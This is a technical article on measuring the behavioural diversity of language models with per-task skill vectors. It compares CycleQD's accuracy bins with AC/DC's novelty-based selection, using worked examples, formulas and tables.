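# Measuring the behavioural diversity of language models by the tasks each one solves

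## What a skill vector records and what an average hides

Researchers compare large language models mostly by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Each model usually gets a single percentage score, and a leaderboard ranks the models by that score. A group of models is behaviourally diverse when its members pass and fail different problems. This matters when several models share a job, because a second model that solves exactly the same problems as the first adds nothing to what the pair can do. It also matters to designers of evolutionary systems, which produce new models from old ones, because they need a rule for choosing which models to keep.

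A task here is one question or problem with a pass or fail result. (Many papers call a whole benchmark a task and a single question an item or an instance.) *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard routine, in which evaluators score each instance, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then aggregate the scores. A model's benchmark accuracy is the average of those ones and zeros, which is the share of tasks it passes. Its skill vector is the list of scores before averaging, with one entry per task in a fixed order. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for the records by which its system, AC/DC, compares language models. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) uses the same record for coding agents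 and calls it a "task-success vector". A population is the set of models being compared or evolved, and N is the number of models in it.

### Twelve tasks and three models

Suppose a science benchmark has twelve tasks, P1 to P6 in physics and B1 to B6 in biology, and three models take it.

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
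| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

These models tie on a leaderboard, but their skill vectors differ. A passes P2 to P5, which B fails, and B passes B2 to B5, which A fails, so A and B differ on 8 tasks. A and C differ on only 2, B1 and B2. Together, A and B solve 10 of the 12 tasks, all but P6 and B6, while A and C solve only 7.

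Coverage is the name that Dai and colleagues give to this joint figure, the share of tasks that at least one model in the population solves. Write $s_{i,q}$ for model $i$'s entry on task $q$, with $Q$ tasks in all. Then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\max_{i=1,\dots,N} s_{i,q}$$

The maximum is 1 if at least one model passes the task. (The original formula uses a logical OR instead, which is equivalent.) Coverage is 83% for A and B and 58% for A and C. Adding C to A and B leaves it at 83%, since C solves nothing that the other two miss. An extra model can never lower Coverage, which makes figures for different N awkward to compare. A task also counts towards Coverage when only one model has the right answer, even if nobody can tell which model that is.

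The Coverage of two models follows from their scores and the number of tasks on which they differ. If they solve $a$ and $b$ tasks and differ on $d$, together they solve $(a+b+d)/2$, because the sum $a+b+d$ counts twice each task that at least one of them solves. For A and B that is (6 + 6 + 8)/2 = 10. When the scores are tied, every two tasks on which the models differ add one task to what either covers alone. This need not hold when the scores differ. For example, a model that failed all twelve tasks would differ from A on 6 of them and add nothing.

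Twelve tasks allow 4,096 possible skill vectors, and 12!/(6! × 6!) = 924 of them give a score of 50%. Some of these are very similar to A's and one is its exact opposite, so A and a second model at 50% could together solve anywhere from 6 to 12 tasks. Separate averages for physics and biology would distinguish A (5 of 6 and 1 of 6) from B (the reverse), but not from C, and 36 different vectors would still fit A's two scores. The average loses the most information at middling scores. Only 12 vectors give 11 out of 12 and only one gives full marks, so the vectors add little on a benchmark that every model has nearly mastered.

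### Do models with equal scores solve different tasks?

All 924 vectors are possible, but real models might have very few of them. If all models solved tasks in the same order, easiest first, and differed only in how far they got, then models with equal scores would have equal vectors, and the average would be a good summary.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, offer evidence against such a ladder. They took published answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, and counted the questions on which each pair of models gave different answers. Among models with accuracy above 60%, pairs differed on 16% to 38% of the questions. Yang and Wang conclude that models which each get 7 of 10 questions right "systematically differ in which 7 they get right". The figures support this less strongly than they appear to, because two different wrong answers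 count as a disagreement but are both zeros in a skill vector. Two models with 62% accuracy could in principle fail the same questions, pick different wrong options every time, and reach 38% disagreement with identical skill vectors. That is unlikely, but the percentages are still only an upper bound on the distance between skill vectors.

Accuracies on subsets of a benchmark do not have this problem, because if two models score differently on the same questions, their skill vectors must differ there. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared three leading models of that year, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, across a dozen benchmarks. They scored within 0.4% of one another overall, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less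 accurate at applying constitutional law. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found.

For some uses, which cases a model gets wrong matters more than how many. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which an automated annotator reads 10,000 patient records for adverse events. One annotator was 93.6% accurate and missed events mainly among treated patients. Another was 93.8% accurate and missed them mainly among untreated patients. The true effect of treatment was 1.0, but the estimate was 0.37 with the first annotator and 1.43 with the second.

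Averages seem to remain in use mainly because per-task results are often unavailable. Every benchmark run produces these results, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators routinely discard them once they have the aggregate score. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, uses averages because nothing finer was available for many of them. More per-task data is now becoming available. OpenEval, the archive that accompanies the 2026 proposal, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, though each dataset covers only 11 to 252 models.

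### What quality-diversity search needs a descriptor for

Ordinary evolutionary search keeps the candidates with the highest fitness, its overall measure of quality. Quality-diversity search aims for a collection of candidates that are both good and different from one another. It judges difference by a behaviour descriptor, a number or list of numbers attached to each candidate. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) explains that the descriptor typically describes how a solution solves the problem, and fitness how well. Candidates compete for a place in the collection only with others that have similar descriptors. For example, a gait that makes a six-legged robot turn right would lose a contest on forward speed, but a descriptor of direction gives it its own place. MAP-Elites, one of the most common algorithms of this kind, divides the space of descriptors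 into cells and keeps the fittest candidate in each.

The choice of descriptor determines which models compete. If it is overall accuracy, A, B and C fall in the same cell and at most one survives. If it is the skill vector, B is far from both of the others and can stay alongside one of them. Dai and colleagues use physics and biology specialists to make the same point against CycleQD, an earlier system that sorts models by binned accuracy. The skill vector is an odd descriptor, though, because its average is the fitness. The same ones and zeros describe both how a model behaves, meaning which tasks it solves, and how well it performs.

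Selection on unaveraged results was in use before it was applied to language models. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) studies lexicase selection, a method from genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs) that selects candidates without adding up their scores. It starts with the whole population and goes through the training cases one at a time, keeping only the remaining candidates that did best on each case. If B3 comes first, only model B survives, whereas if P2 comes first, B is eliminated and A and C go on to the next case. Selection on total score could not distinguish the three models, because their totals are equal.

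The word "coverage" has a second meaning in this literature. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), like much other work on quality-diversity algorithms, uses it for the fraction of cells in the archive that contain a solution. Dai and colleagues define Coverage, with a capital, as a fraction of tasks. High coverage in the first sense doesn't guarantee high Coverage in the second, because an archive might fill many cells with models that all fail the same hard tasks.

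### Skill vectors and task vectors

Model merging combines the weights (learned numerical parameters) of existing language models, usually fine-tuned versions of the same base model, into a new model. Merging takes much less computation than training, so an evolutionary system can use it to produce many candidates.

One common method uses task vectors, which are unrelated to skill vectors. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. "Task" here means whatever the fine-tuning was for. Adding $\tau$ to the original weights recovers the fine-tuned model, and adding several task vectors can produce a model competent in several areas. Dai and colleagues make each offspring by adding a weighted average of its two parents' task vectors to the base model.

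A task vector has one real-valued entry for every weight in the model, which means billions of entries for the models in question, and anyone with the two sets of weights can compute it without running the model. A skill vector has one binary entry per task, and computing it requires testing the model on those tasks. Arithmetic on task vectors does not carry over to skill vectors. A merge of A and B might solve all ten tasks that its parents cover, only the two that both parents solve, or some other set, and it has to be tested to find out which. Distance between weights is therefore no substitute for distance between skill vectors. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states the general point that a set of solutions with diverse parameters need not be diverse in behaviour.

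### Limits of the record

A 1 in a skill vector shows that a model solved a task, but not how. Burnell and colleagues, for example, describe an image classifier that did very well on ships and horses by relying on backgrounds and watermarks. The 2026 proposal for item-level releases gives another example, from a test of basic deduction in the bAbI benchmark. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The analysis grouped the questions by how models' results on them varied together, and the groups closely matched the correct answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models apparently differed partly in which animals they tended to answer with, so two models could have quite different skill vectors on this test and be equally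 poor at deduction.

The record also depends on which tasks it includes. On the physics half of the example alone, A and C are identical, at 5 out of 6, and B looks much weaker, but on the biology half B is far ahead. If the benchmark contained a near-copy of B1 and another of B2, the distance between A and C would probably double from 2 to 4 without any new difference in ability. Averages of benchmark scores have a related weakness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that in its own method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight. Some tasks are also flawed. The item-level analysis found questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, on which some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. This pattern can point to an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. A plain count of differences gives such a question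 the same weight as a sound one. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) warns that comparisons between models can flip when evaluators resample a test set or swap it for a similar one.

A pass or fail also leaves out most of the detail in an answer. A derivation with a slip in the last line gets the same 0 as a blank page. In an example from Dai and colleagues, three evolved models respond to a request for an analogy. One uses finding a book in a library, another uses directions through a city, and the third uses a maze. If all three pass, their entries are the same, so the vectors would not help someone looking for a variety of ideas. A 0 can also be misleading about what a model knows. On a physics question from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, most of the comparison models ran past a limit of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), and answers that did so were often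 marked wrong regardless of what the model knew. An entry from a single run may also partly reflect luck. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) finds that models with nearly tied accuracy can differ widely in how reliably they get the same questions right.

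## Sorting models into bins of benchmark accuracy: CycleQD

CycleQD is an evolutionary method for merging several specialised language models into one model with all their skills. It keeps its candidate models diverse by sorting them into bins by their accuracy on whole benchmarks. Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced it in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (2024), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Dai and colleagues later developed AC/DC at the same company.

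### How MAP-Elites fills its cells

CycleQD builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune first described in detail in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user picks a measure of performance and a few features as descriptors, then divides the range of each feature into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell. In one of their experiments, the candidates were simulated robots made of soft blocks. Performance was the distance a robot covered in ten seconds, and the features were the percentage of stiff "bone" in its body and the percentage of the available space that the body filled. Each feature had 128 intervals, so the grid had 16,384 cells.

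The algorithm first generates random candidates, measures them and places each in its cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the candidate there (or crosses it with another), and measures the offspring's performance and features. The features determine the offspring's cell. If that cell is empty, the offspring takes it. Otherwise, the offspring replaces the occupant only if it performs better. In the robot experiment, a fast two-legged design resembling a rabbit and a slow design resembling a turtle, with a massive shell of bone, both survived because they were never in the same cell.

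### Three archives and a rotating benchmark

Kuroki and colleagues wanted a model that could write code, use an operating system and query databases. They measured coding with MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, and the other two skills with benchmarks from AgentBench, in which a model works over several turns in a Linux shell or a real database. They made three experts by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, separately for each skill.

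An ordinary MAP-Elites grid would need one of the three scores as the quality to maximise and the other two as descriptors, which would favour one skill from the outset. CycleQD instead maintains three grids, or archives. In the coding archive, the coding score is the quality, and the database and operating-system scores determine a model's cell. The database archive uses the database score as the quality and the other two scores as descriptors, and the operating-system archive follows the same pattern. All three experts enter all three archives at the start. Each generation then has five steps:

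1. The next archive in a fixed rotation becomes active.
2. CycleQD draws two parents from that archive, favouring models with high scores.
3. It merges the parents by averaging their task vectors, as AC/DC also does, with random weights that are very close to half and half.
4. It mutates the child. Merging alone can only produce mixtures of the three experts, so CycleQD also breaks each matrix in the child's task vector into components and rescales these by random amounts.
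5. It tests the child on all three benchmarks and offers it to all three archives, where the MAP-Elites replacement rule applies.

So the rotation changes where parents come from, but every archive can accept a child in every generation. The preference for high scorers in step 2 is mild. For each model $j$ in the active archive, CycleQD computes

$$\gamma_j = \prod_{i=1}^{3}\left(0.5 + 0.3\,\frac{f_{j,i}-\min_n f_{n,i}}{\max_n f_{n,i}-\min_n f_{n,i}}\right)$$

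where $f_{j,i}$ is the model's score on benchmark $i$ and $n$ runs over the models in the archive. It then draws parents with probability proportional to $\gamma$. A model with the highest score on all three benchmarks gets 0.8³ = 0.512, and a model with the lowest on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125, so the first is about four times as likely to become a parent.

Kuroki and colleagues ran 1,200 generations, 400 with each benchmark as the active quality. They then took the best coder from the coding archive and the best model at the relevant task from each of the other two archives, and merged the three into one, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

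### The width of a bin

For each benchmark, the lowest bin starts at 85% of the weakest expert's score and the highest ends at 115% of the strongest expert's. Fifteen equal bins divide the range between these limits, so if the weakest expert scores $s_{\min}$ and the strongest $s_{\max}$, the width of a bin is

$$w = \frac{1.15\,s_{\max} - 0.85\,s_{\min}}{15}$$

Each of the three archives has 15 × 15 = 225 cells, and each cell holds at most one model. Together the archives can hold 675 entries, though the same model may appear in more than one archive.

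Kuroki and colleagues split each benchmark into a training half, which guided the search, and a test half for the final results. They used the training half to set the actual bin limits, but the experts' published scores come from the test half, so the bin widths below only give a sense of scale.

| Benchmark | Weakest expert | Strongest expert | Lower limit | Upper limit | Bin width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
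| Coding | 65.8% | 70.4% | 55.9% | 81.0% | 1.7 points |
| Database | 0.0% | 42.4% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 3.3 points |
| Operating system | 20.7% | 30.4% | 17.6% | 35.0% | 1.2 points |

MBPP+ has 399 problems, and the published coding scores are consistent with a test split of 199, about half of them. Each test problem is then worth about half a percentage point, so a coding bin covers only three or four possible scores. The database bins are about twice as wide because the operating-system expert solved no database tasks, which put the lower limit at zero. The rule bases bin width on the spread of scores among three starting models, not on the number of tasks or the reliability of the scores.

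The limits can also be too tight. A plain average of the three experts' task vectors scored 42.6% on the operating-system test, above the upper limit of 35.0% in the table. If scores on the training half were similar, many good child models would have exceeded that limit. Kuroki and colleagues do not specify what CycleQD does with such scores. If it puts them all in the top bin, it treats a model at 36% and a model at 43% as alike.

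### What CycleQD achieved

| Model | Coding | Database | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3 | 5.3 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| Database expert (the best of the three on average) | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning on all the data | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Best other merging method (NSGA-II) | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

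CycleQD's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 52.4 in 2024, close to the score of about 54 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got on the same benchmarks. Both are now far behind current models, so comparisons with other ways of combining skills are more useful. CycleQD beat fine-tuning on all the data by 5.4 points, but Kuroki and colleagues did not tune the mixture of data for that baseline, and CycleQD took about 410 GPU-hours, compared with 200 for fine-tuning. It beat NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that pursues several objectives at once, by only 0.8 points. I would not infer a general advantage from that, because CycleQD was ahead by one problem out of 199 on coding and by 6.2 points on the operating-system benchmark, but behind by 4.2 points on the database benchmark.

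Kuroki and colleagues ran an ablation that gives some idea of where the gains came from. They started with three separate MAP-Elites runs, each with a fixed quality benchmark, no mutation and random choice of parents, then added the parts of the method one at a time. Merging the best models from the three runs gave an average score of 47.6. Rotating the benchmarks raised it to 49.4. Adding mutation with ordinary random noise lowered it to 48.5, but mutating along the components of the task vector instead raised it to 51.7. Favouring high-scoring parents then raised it to 52.4. All five versions used the grid of bins, so the ablation supports the rotation and the task-vector mutation but does not test the bins.

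CycleQD aimed to produce one strong model, and all its published results in the table and the ablation come from the final merge. It kept a diverse set of models to supply better parents for merging. For example, a merged model may score badly because of one malfunctioning layer. Kuroki and colleagues suspect that rival methods discard such models too early, while a grid can keep them until a later merge repairs the fault. They leave teams of models from the archives to future work. Sakana AI's blog post about the method, *Population-based Model Merging via Quality Diversity*, puts more emphasis on "swarms" of specialised models, but its results also come from the single merged model. Later comparisons score CycleQD by Coverage, which its selection rule does not measure.

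### The case for bins

Averaged descriptors suit a search like this one because they keep the grid small enough to fill. With two axes, 1,200 children can plausibly reach a good share of the 225 cells. Each added axis multiplies the number of cells, and Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites*, note that researchers had used MAP-Elites only with two to six dimensions. Three benchmark scores fall within that range.

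The axes are also easy to interpret, unlike a list of 199 ones and zeros. The coding archive shows how good a coder CycleQD found at each combination of database and operating-system skill. Sakana AI's blog post compares this to plotting students by their grades in science and humanities and colouring each point by their grade in sports. Such maps can reveal unexpected patterns. In Mouret and Clune's robot experiment, a narrow strip of unusually fast designs appeared where bodies filled about 7% of the space. These were upright sheets one block thick, which benefited from a quirk of the simulator.

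A designer who chooses the axes also decides which differences between models matter. Someone building an assistant for database administrators may care whether a model can write queries, but not which of two Python exercises it solves. Bins leave out the difference between the exercises by design, whereas a plain distance between skill vectors counts every exercise equally.

Fixed cells make the search easier to follow. Two models that compete for a cell always have similar scores, and a model's cell depends only on its own results. In novelty search with local competition, an older quality-diversity algorithm, candidates compete with their nearest neighbours, which may be very different from them early in a run. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) adds that the niches in that algorithm are uneven and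 vary from run to run. A drawback of a fixed grid, as Mouret and Clune acknowledge, is that it cannot gain new kinds of cells during a search.

Averaging over tasks also reduces the two kinds of noise that Wang (2025) distinguishes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model always gives the same result on 159 of 199 coding problems and passes each of the other 40 half the time. Its skill vectors from two runs would differ on about 20 problems, but most of the gains and losses would cancel, so the two totals would differ by only three or four problems on average.

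But a coding bin in the table above is only three or four problems wide, so even after averaging, a model like this would often change cells between runs. Data noise is even larger relative to the bins. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ over $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which Wang calculates as 4 points for 164 questions at 50%. For 199 questions at 70% it is 3.2 points, or nearly two coding bins. Two models in neighbouring bins might well swap places on a fresh set of problems, though data noise does not move models between bins within a CycleQD run, because they all face the same problems.

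MAP-Elites is particularly sensitive to noise. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) explain that it tends to fill its grid with lucky candidates, because one overestimated score can win a cell, and the winner stays until another candidate beats that score. Noise in the descriptors can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. Averaging several measurements of each candidate helps a great deal, but it requires more testing, which was already the main reason CycleQD took longer than fine-tuning. Wider bins would reduce misplacement with less computation, but they would also put more models with different skills into the same cell.

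### When two models collide

Two models collide in an archive when they fall in the same bin on both of its descriptors. The model with the lower score on that archive's quality benchmark then loses its place, and an exact tie leaves the earlier arrival where it is. Which archives are affected depends on how many bins the two models share:

| Benchmarks on which the models share a bin | Where they collide |
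|---|---|
| All three | In all three archives |
| Two | Only in the archive whose quality is the third benchmark |
| One or none | Nowhere |

Take two imaginary models, D and E, and the bins from the test scores.

| | Coding | Database | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70.4% (140 of 199) | 31.0% | 27.5% |
| E | 69.8% (139 of 199) | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| Shared bin | 69.3–70.9% | 29.3–32.5% | 26.9–28.0% |

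D and E share all three bins, and D is slightly better on every benchmark, so E loses in every archive and drops out of the search. This procedure doesn't depend on which problems E solved. D fails 59 coding problems. E might fail the same 59 and one more, so that removing it loses no solved problems, or it might solve all 59, so that D and E together would have solved the whole test.

If E had scored 32.0% on the database benchmark, it would have beaten D in the database archive and kept a cell there, while D kept its cells in the other two. E would then have survived because of one point of database accuracy, and the coding problems it solved would still have made no difference. If instead E had solved only 130 coding problems, it would have fallen in a lower coding bin. The two models would then have shared a cell only in the coding archive, where E would have lost, and E could have stayed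 in the other two. A lower score can therefore keep a model in an archive, because the descriptors are themselves measures of quality and a worse model is counted as a different one.

Bins can also separate nearly identical models. The lower edge of D's coding bin lies between 137 and 138 problems. A model that solves 138 problems and a copy that fails one of them fall in different coding bins, so they could occupy separate cells in the database and operating-system archives even if their other scores are equal.

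Dai and colleagues' physics and biology specialists can likewise compete for the same "science" bin. A designer who foresees this can give each subject its own axis, but the number of cells soon becomes impractical. With 15 bins per benchmark, four benchmarks need 3,375 cells in each archive, and ten need about 38 billion. Vassiliades and colleagues avoid this growth by dividing the space into a fixed number of regions, however many dimensions it has, and assigning each candidate to the region with the nearest centre. However, the regions no longer correspond to simple ranges of scores. A grid with one axis for every coding problem would have 2¹⁹⁹ cells, so almost every model would have a cell to itself, with hardly any competition to improve quality.

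Sakana AI later developed a merging method that does not use such a grid. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) preserve diversity by making models compete for limited resources, as species do in nature. According to Sakana AI's summary of the method, these resources are individual data points in the training set.

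## Selecting merged models by the tasks they solve: AC/DC

AC/DC (Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities) is an evolutionary system that merges language models, tests them on tasks that another language model writes, and uses their skill vectors to decide which ones to keep. Dai and colleagues released it in April 2026 and presented it at ICLR the same year. AC/DC produces a task force, a small set of models meant to solve as many different tasks as possible between them, whereas CycleQD keeps a varied archive to build one strong model.

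### How a run works

A run needs at least three seed models, all fine-tuned versions of the same base model. One set consisted of three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters: a maths specialist, a coding specialist and a general assistant. AC/DC keeps 16 active models and runs for 50 generations, each of which has five steps:

1. AC/DC draws parents at random from the active models and merges them into 8 offspring by averaging task vectors, as CycleQD does.
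2. It mutates the offspring. CycleQD rescales components of a child's task vector, whereas AC/DC breaks down the full weight matrices and adds random noise to the 256 largest components of each.
3. It runs every offspring on the 250 active tasks, which gives a skill vector with 250 entries. A model's fitness is the share of these tasks that it solves.
4. A judge model reads each offspring's answers to three random tasks, and AC/DC discards any offspring that writes gibberish.
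5. The remaining offspring join the 16 active models, so up to 24 candidates compete for 16 places. The fittest always stays. The other 15 places go to the candidates with the highest scores under a version of Dominated Novelty Search, a quality-diversity algorithm without cells.

Every fifth generation, AC/DC also saves the active models to a historical archive and then renews the tasks. By the end of a run, the archive holds about 80 different models. AC/DC tests them on all the run's tasks, roughly a thousand, and picks the 3 or 8 models with the highest joint Coverage of those tasks. A run takes about 324 GPU-hours.

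Merging sometimes produces models that repeat a sentence endlessly or string random symbols together. The filter in step 4 removes these models, whether or not their answers are right. Dai and colleagues worry that such a model could match a correct answer by accident. An accidental match would be especially harmful because AC/DC gives extra credit for tasks that few models solve.

### Where the tasks come from

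Dai and colleagues call the model that writes the tasks the scientist. They use Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is about ten times the size of most of the models it tests. Each task has a question and a short Python program that scores the answer. For open-ended questions, the program uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge the answer.

The process starts from a few tasks that people wrote. At each renewal, the scientist receives an existing task and three others for context. If the existing task is too easy for the current models, the scientist writes a harder one, and if it is too hard, an easier one. Otherwise, it writes a different one. A judge model compares the new task with the three most similar tasks so far and rejects it if it is too close to them. The scientist then tries to solve its own task and corrects any faults this reveals. Finally, AC/DC removes tasks that no model in the population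 can solve and restores the tasks from which the scientist derived them. These checks eliminate about half of all proposed tasks.

One task from the Qwen2.5 run asks for the probability that two balls drawn without replacement from a box of 5 red, 3 blue and 2 green are both red, given that at least one is red. A merged model worked through the cases and correctly answered 2/7, while the maths specialist among the seeds answered 5/14. Another task asks for a proof of Bertrand's postulate, that a prime number always lies between $n$ and $2n$. Dai and colleagues list this as a task that a merged model solved and all three seeds failed. The merged model's skill vector therefore has a 1 for this task, but its proof relies on the equation $2n! = 2 \times n! \times (n+1) \times \dots \times 2n$, which is false whether the left side means $(2n)!$ or $2(n!)$.

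It is hard to know how common such errors are. Three human reviewers judged 44 of 45 sampled tasks to be well-formed and solvable, but their guidelines were to look at each task's definition and not at how it might be implemented, so that figure is little evidence of how accurate the scoring is. The entries also depend on how brief a model's answers are, because AC/DC cuts off every answer at 512 tokens during the search. Dai and colleagues suspect that this favours models that reach an answer quickly.

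### The case against bins

Dai and colleagues argue for skill vectors mainly by contrasting them with CycleQD. In their example, a physics specialist and a biology specialist have similar accuracy on science questions. In a shared bin, the slightly stronger model would replace the other, whereas comparing them task by task can keep both.

The example is hypothetical. Kuroki and colleagues measured coding, database and operating-system skills, so CycleQD had no science bin into which two such specialists could both fall. Dai and colleagues had no science bin either when they ran CycleQD as a baseline, because they used GSM8K (school mathematics), MBPP (short Python problems) and the same database and operating-system skills from AgentBench.

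The reasoning still applies to any benchmark that mixes different kinds of problem. Models D and E could have solved quite different coding problems and still shared a bin. The example doesn't show how often this happens. All the models in a run descend from the same few seeds, so they may seldom differ as much as a physicist and a biologist.

Dai and colleagues also point out that a designer has to choose a grid's axes and their ranges before the search begins, whereas skill vectors come directly from testing. The designer's choices still matter, though, because the seed tasks and the scientist's prompts determine which differences between models can show up. A firmer advantage of skill vectors is that they determine a population's Coverage exactly, whereas the same binned accuracies are compatible with a wide range of Coverage values.

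### Dominated Novelty Search

A search without cells needs another way to decide which candidates compete with each other. AC/DC adapts one from *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Faldor and colleagues, 2025). *Dominated Novelty Search* observes that a quality-diversity algorithm is an ordinary evolutionary search with an extra step before selection, which converts each candidate's fitness into a competition score that depends on the other candidates. In MAP-Elites, the best candidate in each cell keeps its fitness as its score, and every other candidate in that cell gets minus infinity.

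In Dominated Novelty Search, a candidate's score is its average distance from the nearest candidates that are fitter than it. Let $\mathbf{d}_i$ be candidate $i$'s behaviour descriptor and $\mathcal{K}_i$ the $k$ nearest fitter candidates. Then

$$\tilde f_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{k}\displaystyle\sum_{j\in\mathcal{K}_i}\lVert \mathbf{d}_i-\mathbf{d}_j\rVert & \text{if any candidate is fitter than } i\\[2ex] +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

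If fewer than $k$ candidates are fitter, the average covers all of them. The search keeps the candidates with the highest scores. A weak candidate can survive if it behaves differently from every fitter candidate, but the search will probably discard one that closely resembles several fitter candidates. The fittest candidate has an infinite score, so the search always keeps it.

Dominated Novelty Search doesn't require the user to set limits or cells, though they must still choose $k$. It therefore avoids the growth in the number of cells that long descriptors cause in a grid, and it reserves no places for behaviour that no candidate can achieve.

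Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested Dominated Novelty Search on simulated robots. In one set of experiments, a robot moved through a maze, and its descriptor was a list of up to 30 positions along its path, or 60 numbers. Dominated Novelty Search beat MAP-Elites at every list length. It also did better on a walking task and on an obstacle course where parts of the grid were out of reach. The two did about equally well on an open field, where a two-dimensional grid fitted the problem well. These results support the method for long descriptors. But a skill vector, unlike a position in a maze, is not separate from fitness, and this matters for how to measure distance.

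### The score that AC/DC computes

Dai and colleagues give the general formula in the body of their paper. The score that they describe in an appendix replaces the distance with a one-sided difference. Let $s_{i,q}$ be model $i$'s entry on task $q$, as before, and $w_q$ the weight of the task. For each model $j$ that is fitter than $i$, AC/DC computes

$$u_{i,j} = 100\times\frac{\sum_q w_q\, s_{i,q}\,(1-s_{j,q})}{\sum_q w_q}$$

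The product in the numerator is 1 only when $i$ solves the task and $j$ fails it. So $u_{i,j}$ is the percentage of the total weight that belongs to tasks $i$ solves and the fitter model $j$ fails. Model $i$'s score is the average of its three lowest values of $u_{i,j}$, or of all of them if fewer than three models are fitter. If no model is fitter, the score is 999, which no other model can reach because $u_{i,j}$ never exceeds 100.

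The weight $w_q$ is the share of the current population that fails the task, so a task that every model solves has a weight of 0, and a task that only one model solves has a weight close to the maximum of 1. In a population of 16, two tasks that 15 models fail have a total weight of 1.875, which is more than the total of 1.75 for seven tasks that 4 models fail.

The twelve-task example can be extended with a fitter model, F, which solves all six physics tasks and B1. Models A and B solve six tasks each, so neither counts as fitter than the other, and AC/DC compares both of them only with F. A solves P1 to P5 and B1, all of which F also solves, so A scores 0. B solves B2 to B5, which F fails, so B scores 4/12, or 33.3, if all tasks have equal weight.

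Difficulty weights help B. No model solves B6, so the filter for impossible tasks removes it. The others have these weights:

| Tasks | Solved by | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, B1 | A, B and F | 0 | 0 |
| P2 to P5 | A and F | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| P6 | F | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B2 to B5 | B | 2/3 | 8/3 |

The total is 14/3, of which B's four biology tasks make up 8/3. B therefore scores 8/14, or 57.1, and A still scores 0. If B6 had stayed in the pool with a weight of 1, B would have scored 47.1, but the ranking would have been the same because the total weight is the same for every model. Impossible tasks are worth removing because they take up places in the pool but don't distinguish any two models.

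The weighting can amplify scoring errors. If faulty scoring gives only one model an undeserved 1, the task looks like a hard one that only this model can solve, and the model receives nearly the maximum credit for it. An answer like the flawed proof of Bertrand's postulate could have this effect.

### Why the difference runs in one direction

Unlike an ordinary distance, $u_{i,j}$ can change when the two models are swapped. With equal weights, it does so for B and F, because B succeeds on four tasks where F fails and F succeeds on five where B fails.

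Adding a poor model G that solves only P1 shows why this matters. For each model, the table compares the average number of tasks on which the model differs from fitter ones with its AC/DC score at equal weights.

| Model | Tasks solved | Fitter models | Average number of differing tasks | AC/DC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | F | 1 | 0 |
| B | 6 | F | 9 | 33.3 |
| G | 1 | A, B, F | 5.3 | 0 |

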